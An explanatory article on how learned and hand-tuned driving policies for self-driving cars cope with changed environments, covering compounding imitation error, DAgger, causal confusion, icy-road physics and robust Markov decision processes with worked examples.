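# Whether learned driving policies keep working when the environment changes

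## Driving policies and changes of environment

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Its driving policy is the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. Engineers tune or train a policy in one set of conditions, such as the streets of one city in summer with good tyres, and the car then has to drive in others. Engineers have had to ask whether a policy will still work in new conditions since automatic control began. The question has become harder to answer since neural networks took over tasks that engineers used to program by hand, because nobody can tell from a network's learned weights what it will do in snow.

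### The control loop

A driving policy works in a loop. It computes an action from the readings of cameras, radar and other sensors, the steering, throttle and brakes carry out the action, and the car's new position changes the next readings. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested small driving networks in a simulator built from recorded drives, where this loop ran 30 times a second.

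Samak and Kandhasamy (2020), in *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles*, divide an autonomous vehicle's software into three stages. Perception estimates where the car and surrounding objects are, planning sets a path and a speed, and control operates the pedals and steering to follow them. A policy can cover only control or all three stages, and it can output a whole path instead of a single steering movement. Diehl, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *LoRD*, define a policy as a map from a sequence of observations to an action. In their city-driving experiments, the action is a planned path for the next eight seconds, computed from the previous two seconds of observations.

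### Two families of policy

A parametric controller is a fixed formula or short program with a few tuned numbers. The best known is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). For lane keeping it usually acts on the cross-track error e, the sideways distance between the car and the centre of its lane, with the sign chosen so that a positive error calls for a positive steering angle u:

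u = Kp e + Ki ∫e dt + Kd de/dt

The proportional term, Kp e, steers the car back towards the centre in proportion to the present error. On its own, it corrects slowly or, with a larger gain Kp, overshoots and makes the car swing from side to side. The derivative term, Kd de/dt, responds to how fast the error is changing, so it eases the steering off as the car nears the line. This damps the swings but also amplifies sensor noise. The integral term, Ki ∫e dt, adds up past error and so removes a steady offset, such as one caused by a misaligned wheel. Samak and Kandhasamy give the usual tuning method, which is to set Ki and Kd to zero, raise Kp until the car oscillates about the line, raise Kd until the oscillation dies away, then raise Ki until no offset remains. This takes trial and error, and *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes the same repeated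 testing on a model car.

Even a controller with only these three numbers can perform poorly when conditions change. Its formula doesn't include speed, yet for small steering angles u the car's sideways acceleration is roughly v²u/L, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. A gain that suits 10 metres per second therefore acts four times as strongly at 20. Samak and Kandhasamy say that engineers must tune a steering PID for a specific range of speeds, beyond which it is "either too sluggish or too reactive", and *Proximally Optimal Predictive Control Algorithm for Path Tracking of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) also reports poor tracking away from the operating point. Engineers can switch between sets of gains as the speed changes, or use a formula that takes more account of geometry, such as pure pursuit, which steers towards a point on the path some distance ahead. A car-following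 rule, which sets acceleration from the gap to the vehicle in front, is a similar kind of formula.

The term "parametric" is a little loose, since a neural network is also a formula with parameters. Here it means that the parameters are few and an engineer can say what each one does.

A neural policy computes the action with a network of thousands to billions of learned weights. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace these policies back to ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, and to PilotNet (2016), which learned from human drivers and steered a real car using a front camera. Inputs may now include several cameras, laser scans, radar, maps, the car's own speed and a route instruction. Outputs have moved from steering and throttle towards waypoints or whole trajectories, which a separate controller tracks.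 One car therefore often uses both families, with a network choosing the path and a simple formula following it. Guan and colleagues warn that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the network.

Most neural policies start from imitation learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as an ordinary fitting problem. Given N recorded observations oᵢ, each with the expert's action or path yᵢ, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

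(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

where π_θ is the policy and L measures how far its output lies from the expert's. The recorded driver's destination matters too: at a junction the same picture can go with a left turn or a right one, which is why later systems add a navigation command to the input.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a reward instead of an expert's example. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and at each step receives a reward r_t that falls for collisions or leaving the road and rises with progress and smoothness. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗ r_t, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less common in driving than imitation, and Yang and colleagues describe it as one way to refine a policy that has already learned to imitate. In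 both imitation and reinforcement learning, the training objective directly constrains the policy's output only in the situations that the recordings or the simulator supplied.

### Five kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a driving policy is trained and those in which it is used. It helps to sort these shifts by what changes.

Night, rain on the lens or a low sun changes the camera image, though the road and the correct action may stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In statistics, this is called covariate shift, which *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and correct output stays fixed.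 A PID controller doesn't take images as input, so a change in appearance affects it only through errors in the estimate of e.

When the road layout changes, the correct action can change too. Diehl and colleagues trained a policy on recordings from Boston and Pittsburgh and then moved it to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. There, the car must drive on the other side of roads that look much the same.

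Other road users also behave differently depending on the place and time of day. A policy trained where drivers make room for merging traffic may wait a long time at the end of a slip road in a place where drivers do not.

The physics of the vehicle and the road can also change. On ice, on a worn tyre or with a heavy load, the same steering command produces a different motion, even if every camera image looks familiar. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises this distinction by treating weather and light as changes to the function that turns the state of the world into observations, the road surface as a change to the function that turns an action into the next state, and a new location as a change to the states in which a drive begins. According to *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most research on distribution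 shift concerns perception, some concerns new places and norms, and vehicle dynamics has been neglected.

The car's own errors cause the last kind of change, even when the world stays the same. Suppose a policy trained by imitation drifts 20 centimetres to the right. Good human drivers are seldom in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The policy's next output is likely to be a little worse, and the drift grows. Yang and colleagues describe a minor deviation from the lane centre that accumulates in this way until the car leaves the drivable area. Any of the other kinds of change can start this process by causing the first small error. Those changes also tend to occur together. Snow, for example, whitens the image, hides the lane markings, slows other drivers and reduces grip.

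### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Whether a test can detect this kind of drift depends on how it uses the policy's output. An open-loop test plays a recording to the policy and measures how much its output differs from the recorded driver's actions. The output doesn't change the recording, so if the policy steers toward the kerb, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car carries out the policy's action, and the next observation depends on the result.

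Open-loop tests are easy to run and exactly repeatable, but a low error in one is weak evidence of good driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares open-loop error with closed-loop driving scores for seven published neural policies. UniAD had the smallest average distance from the recorded path (0.73, against 0.92 for Hydra-NeXt) but the second-worst driving score (37.72, against 65.89 for Hydra-NeXt). If smaller distances reliably meant better driving, the rank correlation would be near −1. The paper reports −0.36, which is not statistically significant, and the seven pairs of numbers it prints give an even weaker correlation of about −0.14. It also cites an earlier demonstration that a network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, could match the best open-loop results on a standard set of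 recordings.

Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance better. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic that does not react, and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight policies, the total score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores. The sample is small, and some policies ranked in a different order. SafeDrive, a cautious policy, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed loop, where slow driving loses points.

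Closed-loop tests take hours of computing per policy, and their results vary from run to run. For safety, they are also mostly run in simulators (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026), which are a different environment from the road.

### The generalisation gap

A common way to put a number on the damage is the generalisation gap, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines as the plain difference between the training score and the test score. Tests use different scales, so it is often handier to express the gap as a percentage of the old score, with the sign turned round so that a loss comes out negative:

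gap = 100 × (new score − old score) / old score

Mallak and Maalouf trained a network to steer from single camera frames on rural roads in dry summer daylight. In those conditions it completed 100% of its closed-loop test runs, but each run lasted only 200 simulator steps, or under seven seconds of driving, so the 100% is less impressive than it sounds. When one factor changed, such as the season or the time of day, the average fell to 63.28%, a gap of 100 × (63.28 − 100) / 100, or about −36.7%. The percentage change equals the change in percentage points here only because the old score was 100. Another of their networks went from 59.0% to 54.02%, a loss of about 5 points but a gap of −8.4%.

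A small gap does not imply good driving, so the gap is useful only alongside the score in the new environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy acting at random would probably have a gap of zero. In a less extreme case, a version of Mallak and Maalouf's network that took in sixteen frames at a time went from 61.0% to 60.51% after one change, a gap of only −0.8%. It still did worse than the single-frame network in both conditions.

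### Robust and adaptive policies

Broadly, a policy can be made to cope with changes of environment by making it robust or adaptive. A robust policy is fixed and performs acceptably over a range of environments without identifying which one it is in. An adaptive policy infers the current conditions, or updates itself, while driving. On a road that may be wet, a robust policy always brakes early, while an adaptive policy estimates the grip from how the car has just responded and brakes early only when the grip is low.

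In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue that robust training for every foreseen variation tends to produce conservative behaviour, which can reduce performance, because it puts so much weight on the worst case. They instead keep an ordinary trained policy and add a control law that quickly estimates changes in the dynamics and compensates for them.

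Adaptation has difficulties too. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) points out that training a separate expert for each possible set of dynamics, then picking the matching one on the road, is infeasible when the dynamics vary continuously. A policy with memory can infer the dynamics implicitly, but finding the best such policy is generally intractable, according to *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026), so designers restrict the form of the memory. If the policy's weights change in use, someone may have to repeat the safety checks after each update, which is a practical reason to keep the weights fixed.

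The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. The integral term of a PID controller adapts in a very limited way, by estimating one constant disturbance and cancelling it. Retraining on data from a new city is a different case, because it happens before the car drives there. Diehl and colleagues found that this retraining can erase skills the policy had in the old city.

### The operational design domain

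A maker can also limit where the car drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function", in the words of the engineering standard SAE J3016, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples: a feature that works only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and a vehicle that keeps to a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Only level 5 automation, the highest level on the industry's scale, has no such limits, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*.

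An ODD narrows the problem but cannot remove it. Seasons change in every city, privately owned cars go wherever their owners take them, and a taxi fleet that stays in one district still meets worn tyres, road works and its own small errors. Some failures of driverless cars on public roads began in such everyday surroundings. Combinations of conditions also multiply quickly. Mallak and Maalouf's coarse scheme has two kinds of scene, four seasons, three kinds of weather, day or night, and cars or animals on the road. That makes 96 combinations on paper, and their basic training set covered one of them.

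Regulators also require automated vehicles to stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved global rules requiring automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives states six months to object to the draft regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. Under guidance from the University of York, a car must also detect when conditions fall outside its ODD and then reach a safe state, by handing over to a human or stopping safely. This detection also depends on sensors and software, and the software that has to recognise heavy snow may be a network trained mostly on other weather.

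## Theoretical reasons why trained policies fail elsewhere

The drift that a car's own errors cause has the oldest theory.

### Compounding error

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and a policy makes a mistake whenever its action differs from what an expert driver would do in the same situation. Suppose also that the policy makes mistakes on a fraction ε of the decisions in the expert's recorded drives. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy can make more than Tε mistakes when it drives by itself, because its actions influence the situations it meets later. The paper's bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of T.

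A short argument gives the bound. Until its first mistake, the car is where the expert would have put it, so the error rate from the recordings applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake the car may be somewhere the expert never went. Training puts no limit on the error rate there, so in the worst case every remaining step is a mistake, and there are at most T of them. Multiplying the two gives

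expected mistakes ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes T = 600 decisions in a one-minute drive. If its error rate is ε = 0.0001, the chance of any mistake is at most 6%, but the expected number of mistakes can be as high as 600² × 0.0001 = 36. This upper limit applies when the policy's rare errors all fall at the start of the drive. If they are spread evenly over the minute, the first one comes about halfway through on average, and the expected number is nearer 18. For a two-minute drive, the bound is four times as high, at 144.

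Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems a policy does this badly. Policies probably do better in ordinary driving, because a car 20 centimetres off centre still sees a road much like the one in the recordings, and a decent policy will often steer back.

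### DAgger

The same paper introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). DAgger trains a first policy on the expert's drives, then lets that policy drive. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats the cycle. After some rounds, the training data include the positions the policy drifts into and the expert's actions for recovering from them.

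To see why this helps, imagine that the policy drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Now hand the policy one more step. The outcome changes only if the two disagree at that step. Write ε for the average chance of disagreement, now measured in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u for the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Each extra step then adds at most uε on average, and handing over all T steps adds at most

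uTε

If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is 1 and the figure in the example falls from 36 mistakes to 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06.

That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The two values of ε come from different situations, and matching the expert is usually harder in awkward positions than on clean recordings. The full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. Finally, u is small only where an expert could recover from a mistake. If one wrong turn of the wheel puts the car over a drop, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

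Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that it is hard for a human to label the policy's driving, because they must supply quick, accurate controls for a car that isn't responding to them. They describe a middle case that needs no further labels, in which the expert's recordings include every situation the policy will reach, even if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does. Plain imitation then makes at most TCuε mistakes, which is 0.6 in the running example with C = 10 and u = 1. With a simulator to show where the policy goes, they can reweight the old recordings and reduce the number of mistakes to the order of Tε.

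### When the penalty vanishes and when it explodes

Counting mistakes works best when actions are discrete, like moves in a board game. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the length of such a task may do no harm, provided training minimises the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, discuss that result and explain why it doesn't carry over to continuous actions such as steering. A network can learn a steering angle to within a hundredth of a degree and still never match it exactly, so every step counts as a mistake, ε is 1, and the bound T²ε is useless.

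One can measure the size of the errors instead, but the news gets worse. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of control problems that look harmless: the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away by themselves. They then prove that any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings does badly on at least one problem in the family. Its error in use is at least a constant times

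1.05ᵀ × (the error achievable on the recordings)

until the error reaches a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. At ten decisions a second, 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after ten seconds and about 17,000 after twenty. The 1.05 belongs to their construction and nobody measured it on a car, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does.

The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour stabilises its own environment but destabilises the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which environment is real. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this failure by considering only policies that are stable under them.

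Plain imitation works if the expert's drives cover the possible situations widely enough. More complex policies can also avoid exponential error growth, such as diffusion models, which draw an action at random from a learned distribution, and policies that use action chunking, which compute several actions from one observation and carry them all out before observing again. In a simulation of the hard problem, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and wider data further as remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, so that small disturbances grow unless corrected, no method using recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

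It is less clear how well this explains practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations on 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. A policy that chose one action at a time, using an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. They conclude that chunking reduces compounding error, but that a policy can do this without committing to a sequence of actions. In other tasks, part of the benefit came from learning to predict actions at several time delays at once, which works like averaging several policies. These results may not hold for a car in traffic, where an old observation may not show that another vehicle is braking.

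### Changed physics

All of these results assume that the car and the road stay the same between recording and use. If the physics changes, an action that was correct in training can become impossible to carry out.

Consider a flat bend of radius R. To follow it at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, and the tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal gives the highest possible speed:

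v_max = √(μgR)

For a curve of radius R = 50 m and a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8, a reasonable figure for a dry road, the maximum cornering speed is about 19.8 m/s. With μ = 0.2, for ice, it is about 9.9 m/s, so reducing friction to a quarter halves the maximum speed.

A policy that learned to enter this bend at 15 m/s needs 4.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The dry road allows 7.8 m/s² and the icy one just under 2.0 m/s². On the ice, the tightest circle the car can hold at that speed has a radius of about 115 metres, so it leaves the road whatever its steering gains are, because turning the wheel further doesn't create more grip. The policy's error was its choice of speed, which it had to correct before the bend. Braking from 15 to 9.9 m/s takes at least 32 metres at μ = 0.2, compared with 8 metres at μ = 0.8.

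A parametric controller with a fixed target speed of 15 m/s fails in the same way. The difference is that an engineer can include the friction coefficient μ in the controller's speed formula and change that one number when the road changes. A person or sensor still has to measure μ.

In milder cases the gains do matter. Suppose that a sideways error x shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step if nobody steers, and that steering by u adds bu to it:

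xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + buₜ

A policy learned at b = 1 might be u = −0.8x, which multiplies the error by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 at each step. If the same command acts two and a half times as strongly (b = 2.5), the factor becomes 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1. The car then swings from side to side, with each swing 10% larger than the last, and after 20 steps the error is almost seven times its original size. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that two stable systems can each remain stable under their own policy but become unstable under the other's. A policy that imitates its expert perfectly can therefore still make another vehicle unstable.

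### Misleading cues

A policy can also fail when the physics stays the same, because it has learned to act on the wrong feature of the scene. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, this light predicts braking almost perfectly. A network trained on those images can learn to brake only when the light is on, so it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. A network with the same architecture, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to respond to a pedestrian in the road instead, and drives well.

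"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" uses the term causal misidentification for a policy's reliance on features that don't cause the expert's action, which most later work calls causal confusion. In the paper's formal account, some features of the scene cause the expert's action, while others only correlate with it because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. Ordinary training fits p(action | features), which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. To keep working when the environment changes, the policy needs to predict the action the expert would take if somebody set the features from outside. Switching on the dashboard brake light by hand wouldn't make a human driver brake, so that experiment would expose a policy that brakes because the light is on. Held-out recordings can't expose it, because the light still predicts braking in them.

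The paper's clearest driving figures come from an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy saw an overhead image, and another also saw the car's recent positions. The added history lowered the error measure on held-out recordings from 0.989 to 0.834, but the policy with history drove worse. Average interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94 and average collisions from 3.38 to 6.49, though results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions.

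Recent history is a dangerous input because good driving is repetitive. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light changes and accelerates at every step after that. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, which over 600 decisions is an error rate of 0.17%. But when this policy drives, it repeats its own braking and the car never moves off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs.

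In six simulated control tasks, a separate network was used to predict each action from the nine before it. Its predictions were more accurate for the imitators than for their experts in all six tasks, and for a one-legged hopping robot the error was eight times smaller. The more predictable imitators also tended to earn less reward, and some imitators of a running robot never started to run.

The driving version is called the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next fraction of a second, so a policy that receives the car's speed as input can learn to keep a stopped car stopped. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) confirmed this in realistic simulated traffic. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), each additional input also makes the training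 data sparser, because the recordings have to cover more combinations of values.

Designers still build their training around these cues. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-based policy with 68 million weights and about 1,800 hours of training data. The developers worried about two shortcuts: a policy given its speed may hold that speed and brake too late, and a policy given points on its intended route may steer towards a point even when it lies off the road. They therefore train the network to interpret images first, then add the speed in a second stage and the route points in a third. Even in the third stage, they remove each of the three points 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples contain none. With the same computing budget, this worked better than supplying the points from the start. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026)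 still lists shortcut learning as an open challenge for driving networks.

New designs can reintroduce the problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) improve a fixed robot policy by adding a small network that learns corrections from a human operator. The network is trained to predict the human's action minus the base policy's action. If it receives the base action as an input, it can subtract that action exactly, so the base action cancels out when the correction is added to it. Guo and colleagues prove that the best solution is then the same as imitating the human from scratch. This would do little harm with unlimited data, but a small network trained on a few corrections can't replace a large trained policy. They avoid the problem by withholding the base action from the small network. Their experiments used robot arms, but the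 same problem could arise when adding a correction network to adapt a driving policy to a new city.

#### Flexible policies and false cues

A network that receives whole images can learn to brake in response to a dashboard brake light, whereas a PID steering law can't because its only input is the cross-track error. With n features in view, an action might depend on any of 2ⁿ sets of features, or about a thousand sets for ten features and a billion for thirty. A more expressive policy can fit the recordings using more of these sets. If a set that includes the brake light predicts the driver's actions as well as the set of true causes does, minimizing the training loss doesn't favor the true causes.

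This argument is about what a larger network can learn, so it doesn't imply that larger networks always pick worse cues. The two networks in the dashboard example had the same architecture but differed in what they could see. Spencer and colleagues also point out a benefit of flexibility. When the policy class is broad enough to contain the expert's rule and the data are plentiful and varied, ε goes to zero and plain imitation recovers the expert.

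They also dispute calling the problem "causal". In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the policy could observe everything that influenced the expert, so with unlimited data covering every situation it would learn the right rule. They instead blame a shortage of data, or a policy class too narrow to represent the expert, made worse by feedback from the policy's own actions. De Haan and colleagues' diagnosis calls for experiments that separate causes from correlates, while theirs calls for wider data or reweighting. Both sides agree that more recordings of the same kind won't help when the policy can't observe the cause, for example if the human driver pulled over for a siren and the policy has no microphone. The dispute matters less for a car about to enter a new city, because its data are finite on either account.

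### The unseen environment as a hidden state

Reinforcement learning avoids copying an expert, but it also trains the policy in only some environments. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that the best policy for the training environments can be the wrong kind of policy for a new one. In their example, a robot learns to feed otters in a set of zoos. It can find the otters by reading a map or by peering through the windows until it sees one. Peering works 95% of the time in every zoo, but the robot can learn to read the training zoos' maps perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, peering would be better if the robot misreads the map more than 5% of the time.

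The formal version treats the identity of the environment as a part of the state that the policy can't observe. After training on data D, several environments M remain possible, each with a probability P(M | D). A new drive amounts to drawing one of them at random without telling the policy which. The quantity to maximise is

Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is the score of policy π in environment M. This is a partially observed decision problem even if the sensors are perfect, because what is missing is knowledge of how the world works.

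The icy bend shows why memory helps. Suppose that 1% of such bends are icy, that the bend is a quarter circle about 79 metres long, and that leaving the road is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. The policy can take the bend at 15 m/s, take it at 9 m/s, or press the brake briefly beforehand, at a cost of half a second, and choose its speed by how the car responds. Assume that the brake test is always right. The costs in seconds are:

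| Policy | Dry road | Icy road | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 m/s | 5.2 | 1,000 | 15.2 |
| Always 9 m/s | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Test, then choose | 5.7 | 9.2 | 5.8 |

Testing is best on average, but it is never best when the road's condition is known, because the car should then go at 15 m/s if the road is dry and 9 m/s if it is icy. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. Training a policy to be optimal in each known environment would therefore not teach it to test. The test is also useless unless the policy remembers the result until it reaches the bend, so the best response generally depends on the history of the drive as well as the present observation.

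In a small experiment, Ghosh and colleagues gave a policy repeated attempts to guess what an image showed. Standard reinforcement learning produced a policy that kept repeating the same wrong answer, because in training its first answer had always been right. A policy that ruled out failed guesses did better on new images. They also trained four linked policies on simple video games, each on a different subset of the training levels, and combined them. With 200 training levels, the combined policy beat a standard method on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In one maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard method left the policy worse on new mazes than it had been before training.

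When a policy learns by imitation, the past observations that would reveal ice on the road also reveal the driver's previous action. The policy can then learn to repeat that action instead of responding to the road, which is known as the copycat problem. Leaving out the history removes that cue, but it also removes the evidence the policy would need to adapt.

### The size of a real shift

Each of these results assumes a number that depends on the real world. The T²ε bound requires the policy's error rate on situations the expert visits in an unchanged environment. If snow raises that rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, the bound for one minute of driving (600 decisions) rises from 36 to 360 mistakes, but the 0.001 does not come from the mathematics. Spencer and colleagues assume a value for C, but in a new city the car may meet situations that the expert never visited, which makes C infinite. The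 hidden-state argument requires the right probabilities for the possible environments, and Ghosh and colleagues prove their result assuming that the true environment comes from the distribution the designer had in mind.

The ranking of policies can depend on such a number. In the example of the bend, the brake test gives a lower expected loss when more than about one bend in 2,000 is icy. If ice is rarer than that, always driving at 15 m/s gives the lower expected loss, at least if a crash counts as only 1,000 seconds. Designers who can't estimate the probability sometimes train for the worst case in a chosen set of environments, but they still have to decide how slippery a road to include. Road measurements can help with friction, but to learn how a new city affects a trained network, designers have to test the network there or in a faithful simulation.

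## Theoretical guarantees against change, and their price

Once designers have settled on a set of environments, they can look for the policy that scores best in the worst of them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, worked out a general theory of this problem, and Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a similar one at about the same time. Both papers came out in journals in 2005. Let U be the set and P one environment in it, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to the next. The designer wants the policy π that attains

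max over π of min over P in U of E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ the discount factor. Iyengar treats the minimum as the move of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the environment in which it earns least. The literature calls the whole problem a robust Markov decision process. If the real environment is in U, the policy's average score there is at least the computed worst case.

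Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build U from recorded data, as a region that contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. The resulting policy then scores at least its worst-case value with at least 95% confidence. This protects against having recorded too few drives, but not against snow if every recording comes from summer, so the designer still has to widen U by judgement for a new environment.

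### The robust Bellman update

Dynamic programming solves the ordinary problem by giving each situation s a value V(s), the best score obtainable from there on, and improving the values in repeated sweeps. The robust version adds a minimum inside each update:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) holds the possible probabilities of the next situation s′ after action a.

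Suppose that staying on the road is worth 100 at high speed and 90 at low speed, and that leaving it is worth 0, ignoring the immediate reward and the discount. In the designer's model, the fast action keeps the car on the road 95% of the time and the slow action 99%, so their values are 95 and 89.1, and the ordinary update picks the fast action. If an adversary can shift up to 10 percentage points of probability towards leaving the road at high speed, but only 1 point at low speed, the worst-case values are 85 and 88.2, and the robust update picks the slow action.

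Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, as in the ordinary problem. The inner minimum ranges over whole probability distributions, but for several common sets it reduces to a search for a single number. Iyengar found that the robust calculation then takes only modestly longer than the ordinary one, typically by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of situations.

### Rectangularity

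The robust update takes a separate minimum for every situation and action. This gives the right answer only if U is rectangular, which means the adversary's choice for one situation and action never limits its choice for another. Iyengar describes this as a kind of independence assumption and warns that it is not always appropriate.

Rectangular uncertainty sets fit weather poorly because they let conditions on each part of a route vary independently, while weather affects the whole route at once. For example, a route might have a busy stretch and a steep one. On a dry day, the busy stretch takes 10 minutes and the steep one 5. On an icy day, the busy stretch takes only 5 minutes because fewer people drive, but the steep one takes 12. The whole trip takes 15 minutes in the dry and 17 on ice. A rectangular set also includes the combination of dry-day traffic and an icy hill, which gives a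 worst case of 22 minutes even though the two never occur together. The guarantee is still valid because the set includes both real days, but it is too pessimistic.

A looser assumption, s-rectangularity, links the outcomes of different actions in the same situation, so that braking and steering can both be weak on ice. It still treats separate situations as independent. Suilen and Pérez (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that the results are less conservative but the problems are harder to solve, and that the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. The algorithms in Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, often take only a logarithmic factor longer to solve such a problem than it takes to solve the ordinary one.

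The assumption can't be loosened much further. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that dynamic programming works in full generality only for these two types of rectangular set. Other known types work only when the reward doesn't depend on which state the action leads to, and in that case they give the same worst-case scores as a rectangular set.

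For a general U, even finding the worst environment for one fixed policy is NP-hard, a result Ho and colleagues credit to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. This means that no known algorithm solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only two environments, if the policy uses neither memory nor randomness. In driving terms, Li's construction is a route with n forks. At fork t, turning left adds w_t minutes in the first environment and none in the second, while turning right does the reverse. The total delay is therefore the sum of w_t over the left turns in the first environment, and over the right turns in the second. The best policy minimizes the larger of these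 sums by making them as nearly equal as possible. Finding it would reveal whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals, which is a standard hard problem. With 100 forks there are about 10³⁰ policies to choose from. However, the result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases, and a simple algorithm finds the best split quickly when the delays are small whole numbers.

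Memory removes the difficulty in this example. The delay at the first fork reveals the environment, so the car can take the free turning at every later fork and never lose more than w₁ minutes. In general, however, memory creates another difficulty, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the drive.

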